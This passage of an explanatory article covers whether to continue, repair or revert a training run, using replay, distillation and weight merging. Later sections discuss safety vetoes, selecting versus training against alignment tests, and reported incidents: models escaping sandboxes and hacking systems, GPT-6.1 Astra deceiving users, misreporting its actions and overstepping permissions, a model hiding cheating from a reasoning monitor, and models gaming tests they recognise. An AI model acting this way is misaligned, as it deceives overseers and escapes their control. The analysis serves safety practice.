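\text{repair} &= 2 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 10 = 3.2.
\end{aligned}
$$

Repair is the best option, slightly ahead of continuing, while reverting costs more than twice as much as either. If the damage from a lasting drop is $D$ instead of 10, reverting beats repair only when

$$9 < 2 + 0.12\,D, \qquad\text{or}\qquad D > 58.3.$$

That is almost six times the damage assumed here. Losing a few points on long documents is unlikely to do that much harm, though a safety failure might. The table shows how the result depends on the probability that the drop lasts.

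| Probability that the drop lasts | Continue | Repair | Revert | Damage above which reverting beats repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **1.0** | 2.3 | 9 | 233 |
| 0.2 | **2.0** | 2.6 | 9 | 117 |
| 0.4 | 4.0 | **3.2** | 9 | 58 |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | **4.1** | 9 | 33 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | **5.0** | 9 | 23 |

With damage of 10, continuing is best if the probability that the drop will last is below about 0.29, and repair is best above that. Reverting is never the best option, even when the drop is certain to last.

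The ranking also depends on how well repairing and reverting work. At a probability of 0.4, a repair that removes less than half the damage is worse than continuing. If a lasting drop has a 30 per cent chance of coming back after a revert, reverting removes no more damage on average than the repair does and costs 9 instead of 2, so the repair is the better choice however large the damage is.

The developer can use the same numbers to work out how much a diagnostic test is worth. If a test could show for certain whether the drop would last, the developer would repair only a lasting drop, for a loss of $2 + 3 = 5$, and otherwise do nothing. The expected loss would be $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ instead of 3.2, so the test is worth up to 1.2 in added loss. A real test, such as brief training on old examples, leaves some doubt and is worth less.

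The hard part is weighing a loss on long documents against a gain in mathematics. Rough figures are often enough. In this example, an estimate of the damage would have to be wrong by a factor of six to change the decision about reverting.

### Branching from both checkpoints

A developer who can't estimate these probabilities can run a small experiment by branching from both the old and new checkpoints and scoring all the branches on the same questions. Three branches would be informative for the invented run.

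| Starting point | Training | Result to look for | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | Same recipe, new data order | The long-document score falls again | The recipe causes the drop, so reverting alone will not help |
| New checkpoint | Same recipe | The score recovers | The drop is temporary, so the developer can continue |
| New checkpoint | Same recipe with old long-document data added | The score recovers and the other gains remain | Repair works |

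If each branch is a twentieth as long as the original run, the three together use 15 per cent of its compute. A short branch from the old checkpoint may miss a drop that takes longer to develop, so the developer should first check when the original score began to fall.

The branches should train on the same number of tokens at the same learning rate. Otherwise, a checkpoint from the end of a run may do worse just because the learning rate went back up in its branch. A difference between two branches counts only if it exceeds the noise floor, including the variation between seeds.

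### Mixing old data back in

Data replay means including some earlier training data, or a substitute for it, alongside the new data. If a share $\lambda$ of each batch is old data, training minimises

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{old}}.$$

A change to the weights that damages an old ability now raises the second term, so later updates counteract the damage. A larger $\lambda$ protects old abilities better but reduces how much the model learns from new data.

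Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) measured this trade-off. The company, which sells a service for training models, wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still followed instructions well. It started from Qwen3-8B, an open model. It did not have the model's original training data, so it substituted answers that Qwen3-8B wrote to prompts from a public chat dataset.

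| Training | Questions about internal documents (%) | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-8B) | 18 | 85 |
| Documents only | 43 | 45 |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| Same mixture, then distillation | 41 | 83 |

Adding 30 per cent chat data prevented most of the damage but lowered the score for new knowledge by 7 points. The score for following instructions fell below its original level with every mixture, even when all the data was chat.

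Training a model on its own answers can make it worse. In a direct test, it made Qwen3-32B worse at following instructions. Thinking Machines suggests that this happens because a finite batch never matches the model's usual behaviour exactly, so each batch shifts the weights slightly. After enough shifts, the answers no longer represent what the current model would write, and the model drifts further.

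The experiment also gives some evidence that continuing a run can recover part of a drop in score. When the learning rate declined steadily, the score for following instructions stopped falling and began to recover, but it never returned to its original level.

In this experiment, Thinking Machines added the chat data from the beginning to prevent a drop, so the result is weaker evidence about adding old data after a drop.

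### A short repair using the old model

The last row of the table shows a repair made afterwards. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model grades every token. Here, the student was the model trained on the mixture, and the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B. The procedure has three steps:

1. The student answers a set of prompts, in this case from the chat collection.
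2. The teacher processes each answer and calculates the probability that it would have given to each token.
3. Training makes a token less likely where the student gave it a much higher probability than the teacher did.

The quantity that training reduces is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{student}}\left[\log p_{\text{student}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t}) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})\right].$$

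If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.1, that token contributes $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. If the two probabilities are equal, it contributes nothing.

Distillation raised the score for following instructions from 79 to 83 per cent, which is two thirds of the way back to 85 and close to the 70 per cent assumed in the comparison of expected losses. Knowledge of the internal documents also rose, from 36 to 41 per cent, although this part of the training included no documents.

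The instruction-following test has 541 prompts, so a 4-point difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points without pairing. The improvement is therefore uncertain on its own. The result also comes from one small model, and the company has an interest in showing that its service works well.

The method is attractive partly because it can save computing time. Thinking Machines quotes results from the Qwen team in which reinforcement learning reached 67.6 per cent on competition mathematics after 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4 per cent after 1,800 hours. If an ability originally came from reinforcement learning, distilling it back from an old checkpoint may take much less computing time than repeating that stage.

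This repair is possible only if the developer has kept the old checkpoint. Hugging Face points out that teacher and student must normally use the same tokeniser, which is seldom a problem with two versions of one model. In the invented run, the teacher would be the starting model and the prompts would contain long documents. Since the student learns to imitate the teacher, the long-document score should return towards 68 per cent but not rise far above it.

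### Averaging weights

Two checkpoints of the same model have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so a developer can average them one by one. In a linear merge,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{new}} + w\,\theta_{\text{old}},$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $w$ is the share of the old model. If one weight is 0.50 in the new model and 0.30 in the old one, a merge with $w = 0.1$ sets it to 0.48. This takes no training, although the developer has to test the result. It works best when the checkpoints share most of their history. Two separately trained models may store similar abilities in different places, and their average may not work at all.

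A simple model suggests why merging in a small share of the old checkpoint can help. Suppose the new checkpoint is the best possible for mathematics, the old one is the best possible for long documents, and the loss in each domain grows with the square of the distance from its best point. Giving the old checkpoint a weight of $w = 0.1$ then adds $0.1^2$, or 1 per cent, of the extra mathematics loss that a full return to it would bring, and reduces the extra loss on long documents to $0.9^2$, or 81 per cent, of what it was. Real loss curves are more complicated, so a developer has to find the right share by testing.

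Hugging Face used such a merge to repair a drop in SmolLM3's performance on long documents. The drop appeared on the RULER benchmark after preference tuning, but Hugging Face traced it to an earlier stage, in which the model had trained on 140 billion tokens of reasoning examples. The preference data probably contributed too, because none of its examples were longer than 24,000 tokens and the model was supposed to handle 128,000.

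Undoing preference tuning would have left the earlier cause in place. Reverting to a checkpoint from before the reasoning stage would have wasted compute and, more importantly, given up large performance gains. In one of Hugging Face's experiments, fine-tuning from a checkpoint that had been through reasoning training nearly tripled scores in competition mathematics and programming, and added 10 points on graduate-level science questions. There was also little time, because the RULER test was not ready until a few days before the release.

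The developers first averaged several checkpoints from preference tuning into a "model soup". They then merged the soup, with a weight of 0.9, with an earlier checkpoint that performed well on long documents, with a weight of 0.1. Hugging Face reports that the merged model recovered the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and maintained its performance on a wide range of other tasks.

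This result is better than the simple model predicts for a weight of 0.1. One possible reason is that a benchmark score need not change in proportion to the loss. The announcement describes the recovery without giving the RULER scores before and after the merge, so readers cannot judge how large the drop was. The developers also chose the 0.9 and 0.1 weights because that mixture gave the best results, so its scores may be partly due to luck.

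Like Hugging Face, Arcee AI has used this approach. *Extending AFM-4.5B to 64k Context Length* describes how the company combined merging with distillation to produce a model that does well on both short and long texts.

### Why Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3

SmolLM3 had trained smoothly for two days when its developers compared it with its predecessor, SmolLM2, using checkpoints saved at the same stage of training. After about a trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse, although it had better training data and 3 billion parameters to SmolLM2's 1.7 billion.

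The loss was still going down and the benchmark scores were still going up, but more slowly than they should have. A rule that compared each checkpoint with the previous one would have approved every step of this run. The developers found the problem only because they had an outside reference.

The developers had already tested their changes to the model's design and data, which left few possible causes. One was tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weights between processors when a model is too large for one. SmolLM2 had fitted on a single processor, but SmolLM3 needed two. They had used tensor parallelism in their small experiments at the 3-billion-parameter size without noticing anything odd, probably because every version they compared had the same fault.

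To test the suspicion, the developers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's design and data, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The version with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores. They then compared the weights of the two versions and found that both processors had used the same seed to fill their parts of the model with random numbers before training. The two parts therefore started out correlated when they should have been independent. The developers fixed this by adding each processor's number to the seed, so that every processor used a different seed.

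After the correction, the versions with and without tensor parallelism matched. The developers also trained 3-billion-parameter models with the old and new recipes. These now ranked as expected, with SmolLM3 ahead of the larger SmolLM2 and both ahead of the original SmolLM2. Hugging Face says the team found and fixed the fault within a day of noticing the gap.

The developers then restarted from the beginning, because the fault was present before the first step and no earlier checkpoint could help. They expected that continuing would produce a model about as good as SmolLM2 with almost twice the training compute. They had used only a trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, so restarting meant giving up about 9 per cent of the run, and a corrected run would relearn any abilities lost.

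Nobody trained the faulty model to the end, so it might have caught up later. But the small controlled comparison had isolated the cause, and the new run removed it. This supports a restart much more strongly than the disappointing scores alone would have.

### Why Marin kept its 32B model

Marin's 32-billion-parameter model had a more dramatic problem, and its developers chose not to start again. For about 70,000 steps, it trained as expected apart from frequent loss spikes. The spikes worried some outside observers, but the loss recovered quickly each time.

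The team tried to limit the size of individual updates. At step 56,400 it lowered the cap on the gradient's overall size from 1.0 to 0.2, roughly the gradient's typical size. From about step 72,200 it also limited weight changes whose size was more than two standard deviations above the recent average, and it skipped unusually large updates. These measures may have made the spikes smaller but did not stop them. The team accidentally switched off one of the limits from about step 74,000 to step 80,000, which may have made the instability worse.

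Around step 80,000, the loss spiked and did not return to its earlier level. Marin reported at the time that skipping the step responsible did not help. The team then rebuilt the optimiser's state from the last good checkpoint, which kept the run stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. It also tried Muon, a different optimiser, and the loss looked good at first but later began to climb.

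The team concluded that the fault lay in the model's attention mechanism, the part that decides how much each token draws on earlier ones. For every token, attention computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier token. The score for a pair is

$$s = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. The model turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. If the values in $q$ and $k$ double, the scores quadruple. Two tokens with scores of 3 and 1 would get shares of 88 and 12 per cent, but with scores of 12 and 4, the first would get more than 99.9 per cent. Attention then becomes nearly all-or-nothing, and training can become unstable.

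QK-Norm prevents this by rescaling each query and key to a standard size before the model compares them. Other developers had reported that it reduced loss spikes in large models. Marin had left it out because its 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had been stable without it.

The team added QK-Norm to the existing model, starting from the weights at step 80,000. It kept the optimiser state and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss rose at first because the attention weights had been trained without the rescaling, but the rest of the model could keep what it had learned while they adapted. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens (300 steps) according to Marin's later account, or about 6.5 billion (200 steps) according to the report from the time. The spikes disappeared, and the team trained the model for another 80,000 steps before the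 cooldown.

Starting again would have discarded 2.7 trillion tokens of training, about 42 per cent of the total behind the finished model. Trying QK-Norm risked only a small fraction of that. If the trial took 10 billion tokens and the only alternative was to start again, a 0.4 per cent chance of success was enough to justify it, counting tokens alone. The team accepted that it might have to discard the model if the change failed.

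The Marin team's *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that the finished model beat OLMo 2 32B on 32 of 42 tests. The repaired model may still be worse than one trained with QK-Norm from the start, but nobody trained such a model for comparison. The team regrets not testing QK-Norm earlier.

### How a strict rule would have handled the repair

An automated keep-or-revert loop that compared the loss 100 steps after each change would have rejected QK-Norm in the Marin run and returned to the unstable design, because the loss was still higher than before the change. By either of the team's estimates, the loss took at least another 100 steps to recover.

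The same rule might well have kept Muon, because the loss was lower early in that run. Marin attributes this to part of the optimiser still warming up. A loop that used only the early loss could therefore have accepted the change that failed and reverted the one that worked.

A developer can avoid this by setting a recovery period before making a change, and a limit on how far the loss may rise during it. For Marin, a sensible period would have been somewhat longer than the 1,000 warm-up steps, because a low learning rate can make the loss look better than it will be later. The developer should also keep the old checkpoint until the period ends. Under this rule, the developer may still revert, but not because of a rise in loss they expected from the start.

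### When reverting is the right choice

Reverting is easiest to justify when the developer has identified a defect, can remove it and has a checkpoint from before it took effect. Marin met all three conditions when it reran its cooldown from step 160,000 without the contaminated data. SmolLM3's developers had no such checkpoint, so they had to restart training from the beginning.

Divergence, in which the loss keeps climbing or settles at a much worse level, also justifies going back, since further training from the damaged weights is likely to be wasted. Bekman and Foreman distinguish spikes that recover quickly, slowly or never fully. Only the last kind usually calls for a revert. It is sensible to start by going back a short way and skipping some data, as the PaLM team did. If the problem returns, going back further or changing the recipe is better than repeating the same restart. Marin's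 solution also involved a revert, because the team discarded its failed attempts after step 80,000 before adding QK-Norm.

Damage that grows with further training can make reverting worthwhile even when the cause is unknown. If the long-document score falls at every checkpoint and brief training on old examples restores less of it each time, the drop is almost certain to last. In that case, reverting has a lower expected loss than repair in the table once the damage exceeds 23. Damage of 10 that doubled at each checkpoint would exceed 23 after two more checkpoints. Waiting also means the developer has to discard more training if they revert.

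None of these conditions holds in the invented run. The developer has found no defect, and the long-document score showed no clear trend over the last five checkpoints. A merge takes the least compute to try. The developer could score mixtures containing 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the starting model on development questions, then put the best one through the guardrail test on new questions. If it fails, the developer could try a short distillation from the starting model, and can still revert if that fails too.

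## When the failed test concerns safety or alignment

In the invented run, a 4-point drop on long documents was worth repairing. Suppose the model had instead begun deleting users' files without asking. The developer should not release that model, however much every other domain had improved. Some tests therefore work as vetoes, meaning that a failure stops the model from moving to its next stage of training or use and no gain elsewhere can offset it.

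Many of these tests measure alignment, which is how closely a model acts as its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Others measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems.

### Why one domain can stop a model

In the comparison of expected losses, reverting was worthwhile only if the harm from lasting damage would outweigh the run's gains many times over. A few wrong answers about contracts seldom do that much harm, but some safety failures do, and nobody can undo them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to risks that are severe and "instantaneous or irremediable". A model with "High" capability in a tracked area, such as cybersecurity, must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level must also have them during development.

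Waiting until release to address a safety failure can be too late. In summer 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Gains in ability can also make an alignment failure worse. The expected harm from a model that oversteps its permissions is roughly

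$$\text{harm} = \text{number of tasks} \times \text{rate of overstepping} \times \text{harm per incident}.$$

If a new model oversteps twice as often as the old one and, because it is better at hacking, does three times as much harm each time, its expected harm is six times as large. Yet the better hacking would raise its average score across domains.

A passed safety test is much weaker evidence than a failed one, because the failures that matter may be rare. If a model oversteps in none of 500 test tasks, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true rate of overstepping is about 0.6 per cent. Over a million real tasks, a rate of 0.6 per cent would mean about 6,000 incidents.

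A veto stops the model from advancing while the developer checks the result and looks for the cause. The developer does not have to discard the model at the first bad score, because safety tests have noise and marking errors too.

### Discarding models until one passes

If the failure is real, the developer may train and test new models until one passes. The concern is that this selects for models that pass the test without being safe or aligned, which would be another case of Goodhart's law. Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that this concern is mistaken, or at least much weaker than the concern about training a model to pass the test.

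He supposes that developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned model, most of them bad. An idea picked at random produces an aligned model 10 per cent of the time. The test is right 90 per cent of the time, so it passes nine in ten aligned models and one in ten misaligned ones. Among 1,000 models trained on random ideas, the results would be as follows.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
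| Aligned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 810 | 900 |

A developer who discards every model that fails and tries a new idea each time ends up with one of the 180 models that pass. Half of those are aligned, so the test has raised the chance of alignment from 10 to 50 per cent. Finding a model that passes takes between five and six full training runs on average.

Suppose the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to get round: every misaligned model that fails has nearly the same weights as a misaligned model that passes. The penalty then needs to change the weights only slightly to turn a failure into a pass, and the model stays misaligned. If this happens to all 810 of the misaligned models that would have failed, the test no longer separates aligned models from misaligned ones, and the chance that a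 passing model is aligned returns to about 10 per cent. MacDermott gives this as the probable result, since nobody can be sure how a penalty will change training.

He compares the two methods to two ways of looking for a French speaker. Stopping strangers and asking them to translate a sentence works fairly well. Advertising a large prize for translating that sentence mostly attracts people who have looked up the translation.

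Bayes' rule gives the general result for any test. If $A$ means that the model is aligned and $T$ that it passes, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\text{not }A\mid T)} = \frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \text{not }A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}.$$

The first fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how well the test separates the two kinds of model. The second is the odds of alignment before testing. In the example, a ratio of 9 turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds.

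MacDermott accepts that the method does little if aligned models are very rare and tests are poor. If 1 per cent of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass a test, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2 per cent. Several tests could help if their errors are independent, because their likelihood ratios multiply. A model would have to pass seven such tests for the probability to exceed 50 per cent, and seven tests that all miss the same fault would be hardly better than one.

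### When the retries share a flaw

The 50 per cent figure depends on each new attempt being an independent draw from the list of ideas. Suppose the developer instead picks one idea and keeps retraining with new seeds. If the idea is bad, every model it produces is misaligned. But the test result varies a little from seed to seed, so each model still has a one in ten chance of passing, and given enough attempts, one will pass.

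The table shows the chance that a model is aligned, given that it passed within a fixed number of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Fresh idea each time (%) | Same idea, new seed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 37 |
| 5 | 50 | 21 |
| 10 | 50 | 15 |
| 20 | 50 | 11 |
| No limit | 50 | 10 |

Retraining the same idea without limit is as bad as training against the test, because a pass means less after each failure. A model that passes first time has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If the first seed fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the chance is 10 per cent, as it was before any test. If two seeds fail and the third passes, it is about 1 per cent. A developer who reports only the final pass leaves out the failures, which are the most important evidence.

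This example assumes that the test's errors vary between seeds. If a bad idea that failed the test once would fail it with every seed, retraining would waste compute but wouldn't mislead anyone. Real tests probably fall between these extremes.

Even new ideas are seldom fully independent, because they tend to come from the same people and rely on the same methods. Their success also depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, in which case 19 per cent of ideas work, or hard, in which case only 1 per cent do. The average is still 10 per cent, and a model that passes first time still has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. But ten failures in a row are evidence that alignment is hard, so if the eleventh model passes, its chance of being aligned is only about 25 per cent.

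Developers also learn from failures. A developer who finds out why a model deceived users can choose a better idea next, which raises the base rate, but one who learns only which changes raise the test score will overfit to the test. MacDermott concedes that real developers use earlier scores to guide their search, usually look for the highest score and not just a pass, and can overfit a validation set. He still expects this to be a much smaller problem than training directly on the test. The competition results support him, because repeated testing did little damage there, but those entries could not recognise a test and behave differently during it.

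A capable language model might recognise the test and behave well during it. If half of all misaligned models do this, 55 per cent of misaligned models pass instead of 10 per cent. In MacDermott's example, the chance that a passing model is aligned then falls from 50 to about 15 per cent, even if every attempt uses a new idea.

### When training on the test is better

Critics reply that training and validation signals differ only in degree. Both change which models a developer is likely to end up with, and ordinary training already rewards many things that correlate with alignment. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* gives the example of training on the judgements of people or other models about which answers look good. It quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that all model training involves optimising some proxy for the desired behaviour. On this view, developers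 have to decide which proxies to train on and which to keep for testing.

In Bayesian terms, training on a test usually lowers its likelihood ratio, but it may also raise the base rate of alignment. If every model passes after training, the test is useless and the chance that a model is aligned equals the new base rate. In MacDermott's example, training on the test beats discarding the models that fail only if the base rate rises above 50 per cent. The training would have to make more than 400 of the 900 misaligned models aligned, not just better at passing.

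In his pessimistic case, by contrast, discarding models that fail the test gives only a 2 per cent chance of an aligned model, so training on the test would do as well if it corrected about one misaligned model in a hundred. A weak test is a poor filter, so a developer loses little filtering by training on it. But the developer would also lose a warning sign and still have a model that is almost certainly misaligned.

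The best time to train on a proxy may be early, while the model is too weak to game it. If the good behaviour learned then persists as the model becomes more capable, the training has worked, even if a later version could easily game the proxy. A developer who can afford only one or two full runs also cannot keep discarding them. A good test may then be most useful on small trial runs, where developers can use it to decide which ideas to drop before the large run.

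Other proxies are harmful to train on. Suppose a test meant to detect dishonesty counts the mistakes a model admits to, and fewer is better. A dishonest model passes by admitting none, and scores better than an honest model that admits its minor faults. Training on this score would reward dishonesty.

The same essay describes experimental evidence for the danger. OpenAI researchers trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The model learned to cheat without making this obvious in its reasoning. The essay also mentions a few results suggesting that training against strong and varied proxies may be safe, and it tentatively favours including some proxies in training. Both sides agree that a proxy is more useful for evaluation if nobody has trained on it.

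### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was better at its tasks but had failed on alignment. The model had been due for release in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex in October.

According to a Reuters report in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the shelved model showed more deception than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes did not accurately report what it had or had not done. It also had trouble with "scope authorization", or staying within what the user has permitted. It went ahead with tasks without asking and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe.

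Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in a statement to CBS News between keeping a model within its permitted scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Training that rewards persistence could plausibly explain both this improvement and the regression, since a model that keeps trying to get past obstacles may treat restrictions the same way. OpenAI has not confirmed that explanation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to investigate the cause of the regression.

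The press accounts describe the direction of the changes but not their size, so outsiders cannot compare them with a noise floor. The decision is still easier to defend than an ordinary reversion over a small drop, because two related behaviours got worse, both become more dangerous as a model works with less supervision, and OpenAI already had a model on the market. By reverting, OpenAI lost some time and any benefit customers would have had from the better performance.

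OpenAI cancelled the release without giving up the whole model. thezvi quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that the company hoped to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning and for later GPT-6 models. In a training run, that means going back to a checkpoint from before the faulty stage and branching from it. This makes sense if reinforcement learning caused the problem and OpenAI changes the rewards or tasks responsible. If the fault lies in the base model, the next version may inherit it. If OpenAI only repeated the same training until a version passed, the arithmetic for retries with a shared flaw would apply.

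Many reports appeared alongside news of a separate incident, in which an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September and used a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that this was a different model. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly two and a half hours before it was stopped. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models. That pause responded to a containment failure, while the Astra decision followed poor alignment test results.

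On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still said the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The staff who decide whether a model passes usually work for a company that profits if it does.

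### Safety cases for continuing a run

The day after the Astra announcement, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether training is safe enough to go ahead. They build on the idea of a safety case, which is used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A benchmark score can be evidence in a safety case, but the developer also has to explain why the score supports the claim and what happens if it is wrong.

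The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives the main technical points:

- Developers should review training data both automatically and by hand, and adjust the graders so that they penalise models for exploiting flaws in a task.
- They should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress.
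- Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought.
- Teams should attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train, using checkpoints from frontier runs.
- Live monitoring should alert a person on call and be able to pause a run automatically before it does harm.
- Records of what agents did should be impossible to alter.

OpenAI takes a middle position on training on tests. Its graders penalise cheating in the model's actions, so developers do train on that proxy. They don't grade the chain of thought, which gives the model less reason to hide its plans there and lets monitors keep reading it. The threshold for recognising tests addresses misaligned models that pass only because they know they are being tested.

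The headings thezvi lists for the operational part include written dissents before a run, approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, the ability to pause and roll back, and an investigation into the root cause of any misalignment. He thinks full implementation would be a large improvement on current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count a harmful attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. This seems right for judging alignment, since a blocked attempt is still evidence about the model's behaviour.

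OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard. The September guidelines were therefore closer to a plan than to fixed entry conditions. By November, according to OpenAI, a model needed a safety review before it could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to outside customers. The company also said that it required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that frontier training should have no live internet access.

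Outsiders have started to check some of this. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on thezvi, reports that the published terms give Apollo access to selected checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and records of interventions during training. Apollo will assess, among other claims, whether training avoided rewarding models for subverting their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The commentary welcomes the agreements but notes that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

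OpenAI has since proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026), the company wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to exceed a set level of capability. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this.

### Rules for the next attempt

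A developer whose model has failed a safety test should hold back some tests of a different kind from those used during development, and run them only when the next candidate is ready. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for deception about coding and for behaviour when a search tool is broken. A developer could use one of these during development and save the other for the final decision. Once the results of a held-back test have influenced the training recipe, the developer needs a new one for the next candidate.

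Tests built from known failures are also poor substitutes for unseen tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that behaved badly during limited internal use, in ways that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from these failures, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Passing the new tests is weak evidence about undiscovered faults, as with the sycophancy tests that followed the GPT-4o rollback, so limited access with monitoring makes sense.

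Retraining should change the suspected cause, not only the random seed. The developer can write down that cause and a prediction before starting. For example, if a reward for finishing tasks made the model overstep its permissions, short branches with a smaller reward should overstep less, and branches with a larger one should overstep more. If neither happens, the diagnosis is probably wrong, and the developer should put little trust in a pass on the next full run. Testing the diagnosis in smaller runs is also safer. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied behaviour and checked safeguards in smaller ones.

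The same caution applies to repairs that take almost no compute, such as merging in some of the old weights. If the invented run had failed its honesty test, trying one merge after another until one passed would be a series of retries with a shared flaw. The chosen merge would need to pass a different honesty test before anyone relied on it.

Finally, the developer should set a limit on attempts in advance and report the total with the result, including any seeds, merges and checkpoints that were tested and dropped. Without that total, a reviewer cannot tell whether "the model passed" describes a first attempt or the luckiest of 20. A more useful report would say that the model failed twice, that the developer changed the reward that caused the failures, and that the model then passed a test the developer had not used before.
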